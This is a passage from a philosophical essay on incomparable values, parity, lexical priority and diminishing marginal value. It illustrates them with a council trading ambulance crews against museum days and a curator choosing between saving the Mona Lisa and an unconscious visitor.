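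Broome goes further and argues that vagueness leaves no room for incomparability. Suppose the council could not compare a crew with any number of museum days from about 30 to 50, and the edges of this range were vague. Near the upper edge, the crew would definitely not be better than the museum days, but it would be unclear whether the days were better than the crew. Broome thinks that if only one option might be better, it is better. That would settle every unclear case, so a range of incomparability could not have vague edges. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* notes that this principle is controversial and has many published counterexamples.

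Chang objects to the vagueness explanation by comparing two arbitrary decisions. If a barber gives bald men a discount, a coin toss can settle whether a borderline customer qualifies, leaving nothing important unresolved. But someone who tosses a coin between two careers may feel that the real question is still open. Chang calls this the problem of "resolutional remainder". The contrast gives the objection some support, but careers also matter far more than haircuts, and that difference may be enough to explain the unease.

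On the usual definition, two options are incomparable if neither is better and they are not equally good. Chang thinks this definition overlooks a fourth relation, parity, in which options are comparable without being better, worse or equal. Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. She imagines a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo and ends with a very bad sculptor called Talentlessi, with each sculptor slightly worse than the one before in a single respect. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so they are comparable. If one small change cannot make comparable artists incomparable, then Mozart is comparable with everyone in the series, including Michelangelo.

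Elson (2014) objects in *Heaps and Chains* that "comparable with" is itself vague, so Chang's argument relies on that vagueness in the same way as the argument about hairs. This is a serious problem for Chang because her series depends on many steps that each seem too small to matter.

| Explanation | How a crew and 40 days compare | What the council should do |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | One is better or they are equal, but nobody knows which | Investigate if that is worth the cost, then follow its best estimate |
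| Vagueness | The answer depends on which acceptable rate it uses | Adopt a rate, knowing that no fact requires that one |
| Parity | They are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equal | Choose either |
| Incomparability | No comparison holds between them | Choose either, if a choice only has to be no worse than the alternative |

The last row depends on what justifies a choice. Under Amartya Sen's rule, a choice is justified if no alternative is better, so a person may choose either of two incomparable options. Chang thinks a justified choice needs some positive relation between the options, which is one reason the difference between parity and incomparability matters to her. A council that follows Sen's rule would do the same thing whether the options were on a par or incomparable.

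In practice, it matters most whether the choice is hard because facts are missing, since more research could then prevent a mistake. A planner can test for this by asking what fact would settle the choice. If the council would still be torn after learning exactly how many people each option would help and how much, it should stop paying for research.

Parity also helps explain reasonable disagreement. Wlodek Rabinowicz proposes that two options are on a par when it is rationally permissible to prefer either one. Two councils with the same facts and budget could then make opposite choices without either being mistaken.

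### How permitted choices can make things worse

Suppose the council has funded 50 extra opening days and gives them up for a crew. This is permissible, since 50 is within its range. A year later it gives up the crew for 30 extra days, which is also permissible. It now has 20 fewer days than it started with and has gained nothing in exchange. If it then pays a fee to restore the 50 days, it has what it started with but less money, and it could repeat the same trades.

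One reply is that constant switching defeats the purpose of some options. A person who moves between law and music every year won't succeed at either, and a city that repeatedly hires and dismisses ambulance crews won't get a good service. The reply is right about such cases, but it doesn't apply when switching is easy.

Broome's reply covers those cases too, because choosing a crew over 50 days means choosing it over any smaller number of days. The council should therefore refuse to trade the crew for 30 days unless it is ready to disown its earlier choice. Chang thinks people who face options on a par can commit to one, which gives them a new reason to stick to it. In practice, both replies require the council to remember what it gave up. A written record would help, particularly after an election, though new councillors may have good reason to disown the old decision.

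Risk creates another puzzle, which the philosopher Caspar Hare described. Suppose a coin toss will decide what the city gets:

| Plan | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| X | A crew and £100 | 40 opening days and £100 |
| Y | 40 opening days | A crew |

X seems better because both plans offer equal chances of a crew and 40 days, and X adds £100 either way. But however the coin lands, X's result is not better than Y's, because £100 is too little to settle the comparison between a crew and 40 days. Hare recommends X, though philosophers still disagree. If the problem is vagueness, he is clearly right, because X has the higher expected value at every exchange rate the council could adopt.

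A similar puzzle arises when the goods go to different people. It seems reasonable to call a change an improvement if it is better for someone and worse for no one else. Hedden shows that if some goods are on a par, a series of changes that this rule counts as improvements can end where it began. Suppose Ann and Ben each find a concert ticket neither better nor worse than a museum pass, and adding a free coffee to either one does not change this.

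| Division | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ticket and coffee | Pass |
| 2 | Ticket | Ticket and coffee |
| 3 | Pass and coffee | Ticket |
| 4 | Pass | Pass and coffee |

Under the rule, division 1 is better than division 2, because Ann gains a coffee and Ben is not worse off with a pass. By the same reasoning, 2 is better than 3, 3 is better than 4, and 4 is better than 1. Hedden concludes that the rule is false. A safer rule requires the change to be at least as good for everyone else, which is a stricter condition than not being worse.

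### Mozart, muzak and lexical priority

Some people think that some goods are so much better than others that no quantity of the lesser good could replace them. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill proposed that one pleasure is higher than another if people who know both well would not give it up for any quantity of the other that their nature allows them to enjoy. He thought the pleasures of the intellect and the imagination are higher than those of the body by this test.

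Parfit compared a century of extremely good life with an endless life barely worth living, in which the only good things were muzak and potatoes. Each day of the endless life would be worth something to him, but he thought no number of such days could be as good for him as the century. He drew a similar conclusion about whole populations, arguing that if Mozart's music and the other best things in life disappeared, no quantity of muzak and potatoes would make up for the loss.

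The simplest way to formalise such views is lexical priority, the rule that any amount of one good outranks every amount of another. The name comes from dictionaries, where the second letter affects the order of two words only if their first letters are the same. Some people make a similar claim about the dignity of persons, discussed in the next section.

Lexical priority is extremely demanding when outcomes are uncertain. If Mozart has priority over potatoes, a one in a billion increase in the chance of hearing Mozart is worth more than any number of potatoes. Almost any use of time or money could change that chance slightly, so someone who followed the rule strictly would eat potatoes only to improve their chance of hearing Mozart.

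Infinite values also cause trouble when a government combines the values of different people. Baron and Leshner (2000) point out in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* that if anyone gives a forest infinite value, its average value is infinite whatever everyone else says. If someone else gives infinite value to a hospital that needs the same land, both averages are infinite, and the government can't use them to choose between the two.

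Neither Mill nor Parfit needs the strict rule. Mill's test covers only as much of the lower pleasure as a person can enjoy, which may be limited. Parfit compared a whole century with an endless life, not one minute of Mozart with a lifetime of potatoes. *Millian Superiorities*, by Arrhenius and Rabinowicz, distinguishes superiority from weak superiority. One good is superior to another if a single unit of it is better than any number of units of the other. It is weakly superior if enough units of it are better than any number of units of the other.

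### The spectrum argument

The spectrum argument challenges claims like Parfit's by moving from Mozart to muzak in small steps. Suppose a listener gives up some Mozart for a larger amount of music that is only slightly less good, then trades that for a still larger amount of slightly worse music, and so on until only muzak is left. If the extra quantity makes each step an improvement, the enormous quantity of muzak at the end must be better than the Mozart at the start. Anyone who denies this has to say that at least one step isn't an improvement, however much the quantity grows, which seems arbitrary when the music before and after the step is almost equally good.

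Arrhenius and Rabinowicz assumed that any two wholes can be compared and that "at least as good as" is transitive (if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C). They showed that if the first good in a series is superior or weakly superior to the last, some good in the series must be weakly superior to the next one. No good in the series has to be fully superior to the next unless a further principle, Independence, is true, which says that replacing part of a whole with something at least as good never makes the whole worse.

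In the simplest example, one unit of good A is worth 5, one unit of B is worth 3, and one unit of C is worth 2. Each further unit of a good adds half as much value as the one before. Three units of B are then worth 5.25, more than one unit of A, and three units of C are worth 3.5, more than one unit of B. But the total value of C always stays below 4, so one unit of A is better than any number of units of C.

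A longer series shows where the break comes. If one unit of a good is worth v and each further unit adds half as much as the last, n units are worth

V(n) = 2v(1 − (1/2)ⁿ)

This curve never reaches 2v. Suppose A is the best kind of music, and each later kind is worth 10 per cent less per unit than the kind before. A listener starts with one unit of A and accepts a lower kind only if the new amount is worth more.

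| Kind of music | Value of one unit | Ceiling | Fewest units that improve on the row above | Their value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 200 | (start with 1) | 100 |
| B | 90 | 180 | 2 | 135 |
| C | 81 | 162 | 3 | 141.8 |
| D | 72.9 | 145.8 | 6 | 143.5 |
| E | 65.6 | 131.2 | none | – |

Six units of D are better than any amount of E, although E is only a tenth worse than D. But two units of E, worth 98, are better than one unit of D. So the break between D and E appears only when the listener already has several units of D. This is much easier to believe than the claim that a single unit of D is better than any amount of E.

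Parity offers another way to stop the descent from Mozart to muzak. In *How to Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion*, Chang suggests that at some point the larger quantity of slightly worse goods is on a par with the smaller quantity of better ones. The final quantity of muzak then need not be better than the original Mozart, and we don't have to claim that a much larger amount of almost equally good music is worse.

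For this to work, the two must stay on a par however much the larger quantity grows. Chang admits that parity doesn't usually behave like this. Two careers may be on a par, for example, but a large enough rise in the salary of one will make it better. She thinks parity might still persist in a spectrum. This avoids the sharp break, but it needs a special exception for spectrums, which are the cases that cause the problem.

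### Using a ceiling instead of an infinite rate

The bounded curve comes close to Parfit's conclusion without infinite values. If the series continues to an eighth kind of music, H, one unit of H is worth 47.8 and no amount of H can be worth more than 95.7. One unit of A is therefore better than any quantity of H, though it is worth only about twice as much as one unit of H.

Bounded value and lexical priority treat chances differently. With bounded value, two units of H are worth 71.7, which is better than the 50 that an even chance of one unit of A is worth. The listener can therefore give up a chance of the best music for a modest amount of something worse. But a 96 per cent chance of A is better than any quantity of H.

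The drawback is that more H soon adds very little value. After ten units, all further H combined is worth less than 0.1. The listener should then refuse a one in a thousand chance of losing a unit of A, even in return for a million more units of H. That may be sensible for one person who is tired of muzak. But if each unit of H went to a different person, the eleventh person's benefit would count for almost nothing. As with the flood victims, that is a reason to reject such a curve for benefits to separate people.

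A planner who accepts diminishing marginal value must also reject Independence, the principle that the value of one unit doesn't depend on how many others there are. Suppose a library has ten copies of one novel and a single copy of another that is slightly less good. On the planner's view, replacing the single copy with an eleventh copy of the better novel would make the collection worse, which seems right for books. In other cases, the planner needs a reason why a unit's value should depend on the number of others.

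### Goods that people call priceless

The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied what he called taboo trade-offs. According to *What's bad is easy*, people typically treat a trade-off as taboo when someone asks them to express a value such as freedom in an unfamiliar unit such as dollars. In an experiment published in 2000, Tetlock and colleagues asked participants to judge a hospital administrator who could spend a million dollars either on a liver transplant to save a five-year-old boy or on the hospital's other needs. Participants thought worse of him if he had deliberated for a long time, even if he then saved the boy. They thought better of him for deliberating longer when he had to choose between two sick children.

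The result shows that people object to some comparisons as well as to some choices, but not that they have no exchange rate. The hospital's other needs might include equipment that would save several patients. If the description said so, the same million dollars would represent lives that could be saved.

Baron and Leshner call a value "protected" if a person says they would not give it up for any benefit, and they tested how firm such refusals are. In their first experiment, an interviewer asked 50 students about 13 actions, such as cutting down an old-growth forest or buying clothes sewn by young children. Participants rejected an average of 57 per cent of the actions no matter how great the benefits. When the interviewer asked them to think of benefits that might justify the actions, they found examples for 53 per cent of their refusals but withdrew only about 10 per cent of their refusals.

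Later online experiments gave mixed results. In one with 46 participants, the share of protected values fell only from 57 to 54 per cent, which could easily be chance. In another with 63, some participants looked for exceptions to half of their answers. The share of protected values fell from 48 to 34 per cent among the answers they reconsidered and stayed at about 46 per cent among the rest.

The groups that reconsidered their answers initially gave 51 refusals. Participants allowed a trade of like for like in 20 of these cases, such as sacrificing some species to save more species, and a trade for something different in only nine. The like-for-like answers show that the refusals had exceptions, but they are weaker evidence that people would exchange forests for money, because someone who would sacrifice one forest to save ten has not put a price on forests.

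Small amounts and low probabilities had a clearer effect. In one experiment, 49 people considered whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat that might cause allergic reactions or extinctions. In cases where they had refused to accept any harm, they still approved the wheat 43 per cent of the time if the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was one in ten million, compared with 7.5 per cent if the chance was one in ten. If a harm were infinitely bad, no finite benefit could justify even the smaller chance. Some participants may have treated one in ten million as zero, but in another experiment the amount of harm mattered as well as its probability.

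Baron and Leshner also asked 52 people to imagine they were the US president and had to cut one of two programmes. In two thirds of the conflicts between protected values, participants did not think it would be wrong to cut either programme. In 23 per cent of these conflicts, they said such choices can always be avoided, compared with 12 per cent for ordinary values. So some people may keep refusing to trade off a value only because they expect never to face the conflict.

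Baron and Leshner describe protected values as "strong opinions, weakly held". That description fits many of their participants' answers, but most participants were students and all the choices were hypothetical. Participants asked to reconsider may also have guessed which answer the researchers wanted.

Some refusals to trade one good for another may not be claims about value. Lim and Baron, who compared people in Malaysia, Singapore and the United States, discuss the idea that protected values come from rules about what one may do, such as "do not harm the environment". People who would not cut down a forest for any reward may still be unwilling to spend all they have on saving one. An infinite exchange rate would account for their refusal to cut it down, but would wrongly imply that they would spend everything to save it.

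### Does every choice reveal an exchange rate?

Economists often reply that anyone who acts has an exchange rate, whether they admit it or not. A person who crosses a busy street to collect a $1,000 prize accepts a small risk of death for money. A city that spends a million pounds on a museum when the money could have saved one more life a year has put the museum first, and refusing to discuss the rate does not help the people it could have saved.

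The argument is useful for finding waste. Suppose one city department pays two million pounds for each life it saves, while another turns down a project that would save lives for 100,000 pounds each. Moving two million pounds from the first department to the second would save 20 lives instead of one. The council can see this without knowing what a life is worth in money, because it only has to compare the number of lives saved.

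A single choice is not enough to establish an exchange rate. If the council keeps a crew instead of taking 40 opening days, the most we can infer is that the crew is worth 40 days or more to it. Next year it might give up a crew for 35 days. No fixed rate fits both decisions, although both fit a range of 20 to 60 days. An economist could call one of them a mistake or assume that the council changed its mind, but the choices alone do not prove either explanation. The council could also have chosen by tossing a coin, without comparing the value of the crew and the days.

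*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* makes a related criticism of AI systems that infer one utility function from people's behaviour. It lists alternatives, including partial rankings and utilities made up of several numbers or an interval. Intervals have a weakness if one option counts as better only when its whole interval lies above the other's. If 40 opening days are worth 30 to 50 points and 41 days are worth 31 to 51, the intervals overlap, so 41 days would not count as better than 40. Chang argues in *Parity, interval value, and choice* (2005) that no interval representation is compatible with parity. A set of acceptable rates avoids the overlap problem because 41 days are better than 40 at every rate in the set.

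Raz gives a different reason to resist the economists' argument. Many people would be indignant if a stranger offered them money to leave their spouse for a month. In Raz's view, people willing to trade companionship for money are not capable of that kind of companionship. He does not think that taking the money is against reason, or that those who refuse must value companionship above money. Chang objects that Raz's view makes incommensurability depend on social conventions. Also, many devoted spouses take well-paid jobs far from home, so the offer may insult them because of what it implies about their marriage, even if they would accept the same sum as a salary.

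The economists are right that choosing means giving something up, even when nobody calculates how much, but they go too far when they treat each choice as a measurement of value. An official who needs a single figure can pick one from the acceptable range and apply it consistently, as long as nobody later mistakes it for the true rate. The range still rules out some choices. If every acceptable rate lies between 20 and 60 opening days per crew, a council would be wrong to refuse 70 days in exchange for a crew, or to give up a crew for 15.

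## Whether to save an artwork or a person

A city council can find a range of acceptable exchange rates between ambulance crews and museum days because it makes such choices every year, but hardly anyone has practice trading a masterpiece for a life. The National High School Ethics Bowl's *Fire at the Louvre*, a case for student debates, describes a curator, Paul, in a burning museum. He can risk his life to carry out either the *Mona Lisa* or an unconscious visitor. Paul has spent his life studying Renaissance art and loves the painting more than anything else. About six million people come to see it every year.

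Nobody would blame Paul for getting out, because the danger excuses him from attempting a rescue. But if both rescues are equally dangerous and he has decided to attempt one, the danger no longer explains why he leaves the visitor behind, and only the value of the painting could justify it. So saving the painting could be wrong even though the visitor ends up no worse off than if Paul had fled.

### What makes the painting valuable

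Price is a poor guide to a painting's value. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Art* distinguishes a work's auction price from its artistic value, which is how good it is as art. Leonardo's *Salvator Mundi* sold for more than Manet's *Spring*, but *Spring* could still be the better artwork. Many philosophers think artistic value is a final value, meaning that a great painting is worth having for its own sake. If they are right, Paul has a reason to save the *Mona Lisa* that doesn't depend on the benefit to its visitors.

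In the "Hedonism" chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore gave a famous argument that beauty has this kind of value. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick had written that no one would think it rational to aim at beauty in nature that no human being could ever contemplate. Moore asked his readers to imagine two worlds that no human being can ever see. One contains everything they most admire, such as mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars, in perfect proportion. The other is a heap of filth. Moore thought it would still be better that the beautiful world exist, and that anyone who agrees must count beauty itself as good.

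We can't easily tell how far to trust this judgement, because comparing the two worlds means picturing them, and picturing filth is unpleasant. Moore's conclusion was modest anyway, since he accepted that every actual choice has some effects on conscious beings that matter more than mere beauty. In *The Ideal*, a later chapter, he called the value of unseen beauty negligible compared with the value of people's awareness of beauty. Suppose the Louvre planned to seal the *Mona Lisa* in a vault that nobody would ever open. Moore's argument would give Paul some reason to save it, but hardly enough to justify leaving a person in the fire.

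In *Artworks are Not Valuable for Their Own Sake*, Stang argues that artistic value isn't final. He thinks a painting is good as art because people who understand it have experiences that are valuable for their own sake. This doesn't make the painting a mere device for producing pleasure. A pill that gave someone exactly the experience of hearing Mahler's Sixth Symphony would not be good art, because the person would not be experiencing the pill.

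Other defenders of this theory had inferred that the work must share the final value of the experience, since nobody could have the experience without the work. Stang answers with the example of a dramatic rest in a Beethoven sonata. The sonata could not exist without that rest, but the rest is valuable only for what it contributes to the music.

Stang's main argument is about imaginary film lovers, the Cinemaniacs, who insist on watching the original print of every film, the one the editor physically put together. They look down on anyone who has seen only a copy, though they admit that nobody could see the difference. Stang thinks they are clearly irrational. But people who believe in the final value of paintings can't explain why the Cinemaniacs are irrational, because they value an original painting above an indistinguishable copy in the same way. If artistic value depends on experiences,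 the explanation is that a perfect copy offers the same experience and so has the same artistic value.

A believer in final value might reply that film-makers expect cinemas to show many prints of a film, while Leonardo worked on a single panel. That explains why people treat film and painting differently, but Stang could still ask why it should make an original painting better as art than a perfect copy.

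His argument is persuasive about artistic value, though it leaves room for other kinds. He accepts that originals also have what he calls artifact value, which comes from their connection with important people, places or events, and which Picasso's shaving kit might have too. He allows that artworks may be valuable for their own sake for some reason other than their quality as art. He also thinks museums should do their utmost to preserve original paintings, because nobody can yet make an indistinguishable copy.

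### Irreplaceable value

In *Irreplaceable Value*, the philosopher Gwen Bradford (2024) imagines that a demon destroys the Sistine Chapel without hurting anyone. The best living architects and artists then build a new chapel and fill it with even more impressive work. The total value of the world's art might be higher than before, yet people would still have reason to mourn the old chapel. If the total were all that mattered, they would even have had a reason to demolish it themselves.

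According to Bradford, an object has irreplaceable value when its value depends on properties that no new object could have. An artist can make another beautiful ceiling, but not another one that Michelangelo painted. A unique history isn't enough, because every penny has its own combination of scratches and dirt. The history has to support something that makes the object good, such as its being an antique or showing great talent.

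It also has to be central to the object's value. The exact look of a sunset may depend on specks of dust that have drifted all over the planet, but other dust would have done just as well. The patina on an early nineteenth-century Shaker chair, by contrast, comes from generations of household use, and it would be fake if the same dirt had gathered in the last few years.

Irreplaceable value comes in degrees, so it doesn't have lexical priority over other goods. Suppose the demon will destroy a sentimental cottage scene by Thomas Kinkade unless someone lives on thin gruel for the rest of their life. The picture is irreplaceable, but Bradford thinks it isn't worth the sacrifice. She expects that many people would accept some loss of well-being to save Monet's *Water Lilies*, and that a few might give their lives for it.

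Bradford assumes that art has this kind of value without trying to prove it. If she is right, Paul's love for the *Mona Lisa* is not the main reason to save it. Everyone has a reason to protect a great painting for its own sake, whereas a four-year-old's drawing may give strangers no such reason, even if it is irreplaceable to her parents. Even a perfect copy would not make up for the painting's loss. Much of what Bradford describes is close to Stang's artifact value, so someone could accept that the copy is equally good as art and still think the fire destroyed something nobody could restore.

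### Six million hours a year

A simple sum seems to favour the painting. If each of its six million annual visitors gains an hour of valuable experience, together they gain six million hours a year. Suppose the unconscious visitor would otherwise live for another 40 years and be awake for 16 hours a day. That is about 234,000 waking hours, which the painting's visitors would match in about two weeks. Over a century, they would gain more hours than 2,500 such lives contain.

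This greatly overstates the painting's value. Few people in a crowded gallery can spend an hour looking at one picture. More importantly, if the picture burned, visitors would lose only its marginal value, the difference between seeing the *Mona Lisa* and doing the next best thing, such as looking at other masterpieces or a good copy. If a person's enjoyment of great paintings grows with the logarithm of the number they can see, losing one painting out of a thousand reduces it by 0.001 points, while losing one out of two would reduce it by 0.69.

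The table shows how much these corrections matter. It gives the painting's advantage over the next best thing, using ordinary waking hours as the unit, so a figure of 0.1 means that ten hours with the *Mona Lisa* add as much value as one extra hour of life.

| Time each person spends with the painting | Advantage per hour | Total gain per year, in waking hours | Time needed to match the visitor's remaining life |
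|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 | 6,000,000 | 2 weeks |
| 1 hour | 0.1 | 600,000 | nearly 5 months |
| 1 minute | 0.1 | 10,000 | 23 years |
| 1 minute | 0.01 | 1,000 | 234 years |

The yearly gain falls by a factor of 6,000 between the first row and the last. Diminishing marginal value therefore greatly weakens the argument from numbers, but it does not refute it. The painting is about five centuries old and might survive for several more, so even the yearly gain in the last row could eventually add up to enough to favour saving it. The figures also leave out the grief of the visitor's family, the good that the visitor might do, and what artists and scholars would have learned from the original.

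Copies may also be worth less than the table suggests. In "The Ideal", Moore held that admiring something beautiful is much better if the admirer correctly believes it is real, and worse if the belief is false. If so, a museum that secretly hung a copy would give its visitors less than they thought they were getting. Labeling the copy would remove the false belief, but visitors would still miss whatever they value in seeing the panel Leonardo painted.

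Uniqueness also counts in the painting's favour. About 650 Stradivarius violins survive. Bradford says she might take a bullet for the last one, but that dying for one of several would be excessive. She infers that people have stronger reasons to protect such objects when fewer remain, and she draws a curve that resembles 1/x, where x is the number remaining. The marginal value of a good also follows 1/x if its total value is logarithmic.

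Uniqueness and diminishing value are therefore less opposed than they seem. How much value the *Mona Lisa* adds depends largely on what kind of thing we take it to be. It adds little as one of thousands of great paintings, and more as one of the few surviving paintings by Leonardo. As the only *Mona Lisa*, it is both the first and the last unit of its kind. Bradford thinks the reasons to protect the last violin become stronger, but she doesn't think the amount of its value increases. On either account, being the only one of its kind cannot be decisive, because Kinkade's cottage scene is also the only one of its kind.

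### Whether small benefits add up

Some philosophers would reject the sum even if the figures were correct. T. M. Scanlon gave the best-known example in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Equipment in the transmitter room of a television station has crushed Jones's hand and is giving him extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuers can free him only by switching off the transmitter for fifteen minutes, which would interrupt a World Cup match that millions of people are watching. The match will last another hour. His injury will not get worse if they wait, but the shocks will continue.

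Scanlon thought the rescuers should free Jones at once, whether a million people are watching or a hundred million. A hundred million viewers would lose 25 million hours between them, more than four times the annual total at the Louvre, but each would miss at most fifteen minutes of a football match. On Scanlon's theory, people object to a rule on their own behalf, so the viewers cannot combine their small complaints into one that outweighs Jones's. The unconscious visitor, who will die without rescue, has a stronger complaint than Jones, and each person who misses the *Mona Lisa* will lose an hour at most.

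A rule against ever adding up harms would be hard to accept, since it would give no reason to save five people instead of one. Scanlon was open to letting numbers count when the harms are similar enough in seriousness. Under this idea, known as limited aggregation, many people's paralysis might outweigh one death, but no number of headaches could.

In *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014), the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve proposed a test for which harms are similar enough to be weighed against each other. A smaller harm can be weighed against a larger one if a person could permissibly avoid the smaller harm to themselves instead of saving a stranger from the larger one. For example, someone might be allowed to keep their legs even if giving them up would save a stranger's life. But nobody may let a stranger burn to death for an hour in a gallery, so by this test the visitors' hours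 do not count against the unconscious person's life, however many there are.

Limited aggregation resembles a ceiling on the value of small benefits, but it disregards those benefits only when something as serious as a death is at stake. On this view, a museum choosing between two exhibitions should still prefer the one that benefits more people, whereas under a ceiling a further million visits could count for almost nothing even in that choice.

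But harms can form a series like the one from Mozart to muzak. Suppose a thousand lost legs outweigh one death, and a million broken fingers outweigh a thousand lost legs, but broken fingers are too minor to compete with a death. If a rescuer can prevent only one of the three, each option loses to another. Voorhoeve's solution is to compare every harm with the most serious one present. This excludes the fingers, so the rescuer should save the legs. But if nobody's life were in danger, the rescuer should save the fingers instead. It seems odd that a life the rescuer isn't going to save can determine whether to save the legs or the fingers.

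Alastair Norcross and some other consequentialists avoid this problem by accepting that enough headaches can outweigh a death. They can point out that people already accept tiny risks of death for convenience, which the next section discusses. Their position is more orderly, but it requires leaving Jones in pain if enough people are watching football. For the fire at the Louvre, limited aggregation seems better, because each visitor would lose very little compared with the unconscious person, who would die.

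### Dignity and price

The sum may also be objectionable because it measures a person's life in hours of sightseeing. Immanuel Kant argued in 1785 that anything with a price can be replaced by an equivalent, but that people have dignity and so have no equivalent. In the first row of the table, 40 years of a person's life are equivalent to two weeks of crowds. A follower of Kant would object even if the figure were two thousand years of crowds, because they would think it wrong to look for an equivalent at all.

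J. David Velleman develops this idea in *A Right of Self-Termination?*, an essay about smoking and assisted suicide. He argues that what is good for a person matters only because the person matters. Someone who trades their life for pleasure, or to escape pain, therefore treats themselves, the source of those goods' value, as just another good. People must respect dignity, but they have no duty to produce as much of it as possible. For example, they must respect everyone who exists, but they have no duty to increase the population.

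Calling the visitor priceless doesn't automatically mean that Paul should rescue the visitor rather than the painting. Velleman says that respecting people does not always mean keeping them alive. He also thinks some objects have a kind of dignity, which is why librarians destroy tattered books and honour guards destroy tattered flags instead of letting them decay. A great painting might have dignity too. But Velleman holds that the dignity of things differs from that of persons, and he is inclined to think that it comes from persons. That would be a good reason to put the visitor first.

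In *Great Beyond All Comparison*, Kenneth Walden (2023) distinguishes two defenses of the claim that a person's value is incomparable. One is that such comparisons are inappropriate. He quotes Velleman's view that appreciating a person properly involves "a refusal to make comparisons". The other, which Walden defends, is that the comparison is impossible because a person's value is too great.

Walden's argument starts from two premises. The first is that every person is worth at least as much as any possible thing, where a thing is an item whose value depends entirely on its relation to persons. The second is that there is no finite limit to how valuable a thing could be. If seeing a nice painting is worth a little to each viewer, enough viewers could bring the total above any finite figure. A person's value therefore can't be finite. Walden uses a sum much like the one about the *Mona Lisa*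 to argue that no finite amount of value could outweigh a person.

The first premise is the weak point. Walden supports it with the principle that a thing can't be worth more than whatever makes it valuable. A muffin, for example, can't be worth more than the pleasure and nourishment it provides. But this principle shows at most that a painting can't be worth more than all the people who value it, taken together. Suppose each person is worth 1,000 points and six million people each gain a thousandth of a point from the painting. The painting is then worth 6,000 points, more than one person but far less than the six billion points its viewers are worth together. Velleman's argument has a similar gap, because it concerns people who give up their own lives for their own good, not the loss of one person's life for the good of others.

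Mathematicians can also compare infinite quantities, so infinite value alone would not make persons incomparable. Walden responds by imagining people who value ever larger mathematical sets. If such people are possible, the value of things could also exceed every infinite size, and a person's value would have to lie beyond any size. This argument works only if valuing a thing can make it as valuable as the valuer takes it to be, without limit. That assumption is much more doubtful than the claim that persons matter more than paintings.

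If the value of persons is incomparable, it is hard to explain why a rescuer who can save either twelve visitors or one usually ought to save the twelve. Walden acknowledges that much of ethical theory would then be groundless if duties rest on the value of persons and settling conflicts between duties depends on comparing those values. Walden (2020) adds in *Incomparable Numbers* that if the value of persons is incomparable, their claims on a rescuer probably are too.

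Incomparability alone wouldn't give Paul a reason to save the visitor either, because if a person and a painting can't be compared in any way, he can't conclude that the person matters more. As Walden notes, Kant makes a comparison of sorts when he puts dignity infinitely far above price. Someone who relies on that ranking accepts a form of lexical priority, which has a familiar problem with tiny chances. It would require Paul to help the visitor even if his help gave them only a one in a billion chance of surviving, when most people would probably want him to take the painting.

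The most defensible part of the argument from dignity is the more modest claim that people should not treat a person as a valuable thing that could fairly be exchanged for a large enough quantity of something else. This applies even though the visitor is unconscious, because someone who has fainted has as much to lose as anyone else in the building.

### Nicolson's claim

People who think the painting should come first can give reasons other than its viewers' pleasure. In February 1944, Allied armies were fighting in Italy and the British press was arguing about the destruction of historic buildings. The writer and politician Harold Nicolson argued in *Marginal Comment*, his *Spectator* column, that major works of art should be saved even if people died as a result, because "the irreplaceable is more important than the replaceable". He wrote that he would let himself be shot to preserve Giotto's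 frescoes, and that he would save St Mark's in Venice even if he knew that his sons would die for it. In a hundred years, he reasoned, it would not matter whether he or his children had survived, but the loss of the Piazza would still matter.

Nicolson's view is a better case for saving the *Mona Lisa* than the sum of small pleasures is. Scanlon's objection doesn't apply to it, and it also explains why many new masterpieces would not make the loss acceptable. Nicolson was also right about lives in one sense, since the world will soon have as many people as before, whoever dies in the fire, but will never have another *Mona Lisa*.

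His point about the next hundred years is less convincing. The visitor will be dead by then whatever Paul does, but that doesn't make it any less bad for the visitor to die today. If the importance of a loss depended on whether it still mattered at some distant date, we could choose a date by which the painting's wooden panel would have rotted anyway and conclude that the painting doesn't matter either.

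Nicolson did not apply his principle consistently. He said that as a commander he would reduce a purely historical building to rubble if that made his men safer, although historical buildings are irreplaceable too. He would not die for the frescoes of Sodoma, a lesser painter. He admitted that by works of major artistic value he might really mean the ones he happened to like, and he could not say whether he had ten lives or three million in mind. Kinkade's cottage scene is also irreplaceable, yet nobody thinks it outranks a life. Nicolson seems to have been moved by artistic greatness rather than irreplaceability.

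A week later, The Spectator (1944) printed a verse reply from a reader in Glasgow. The reader compared Nicolson to Jephthah, who sacrifices his daughter in the Bible, and objected to the idea that Nicolson himself was replaceable. The reader offered to die for Nicolson's column but not for the frescoes.

The joke raises a serious objection. Even if somebody else can do the visitor's job, nobody else can have had the visitor's childhood or be the friend that the visitor's friends have known for years. On Bradford's analysis, such histories can make parts of a person's life irreplaceably valuable, as when a man watches a sunset with a dying friend for the last time. She thinks persons also have a distinct and perhaps more important kind of irreplaceable value, which is equal in everyone and doesn't depend on their history, but she doesn't explain what it consists of. Her analysis of art can't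 explain it, because philosophers usually trace the value of persons to consciousness or rational autonomy, which new people will also have.

A simpler difference may be enough. The visitor loses everything by dying, whereas only other people lose anything if the painting burns. Nicolson compared how the world would look with and without each of them, which leaves out the visitor's own loss.

In *Man and His Work*, a letter in the same issue as the verse, the bishop Hensley Henson (1944) gave another reason to put people first. He argued that if a just war required people to give up lives that held the hopes of the future, they could hardly refuse to give up buildings that recorded the achievements of the past. Similarly, the visitor may still do something new, while the *Mona Lisa* is finished. But this can't be the main reason to save the visitor, because then Paul could leave behind anyone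 who was old or very ill.

Nicolson also failed to distinguish between sacrificing his own life and sacrificing someone else's. Many people would admire somebody who chose to die for Giotto's frescoes, and Paul may risk his own life for the *Mona Lisa* if he wishes. But Nicolson had no right to sacrifice his sons, and the unconscious visitor hasn't agreed to be sacrificed.

### All the world's art against one life

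Suppose the fire threatened every work of art, including all paintings, buildings, novels, scores and recordings, and Paul could save either all the art or the visitor. The loss per work, as well as the total loss, would be greater than if a single work burned, because no substitutes would remain. On the logarithmic curve used earlier, a person who has a thousand paintings and loses 999 of them loses about 6.9 points, nearly seven thousand times as much as from losing one.

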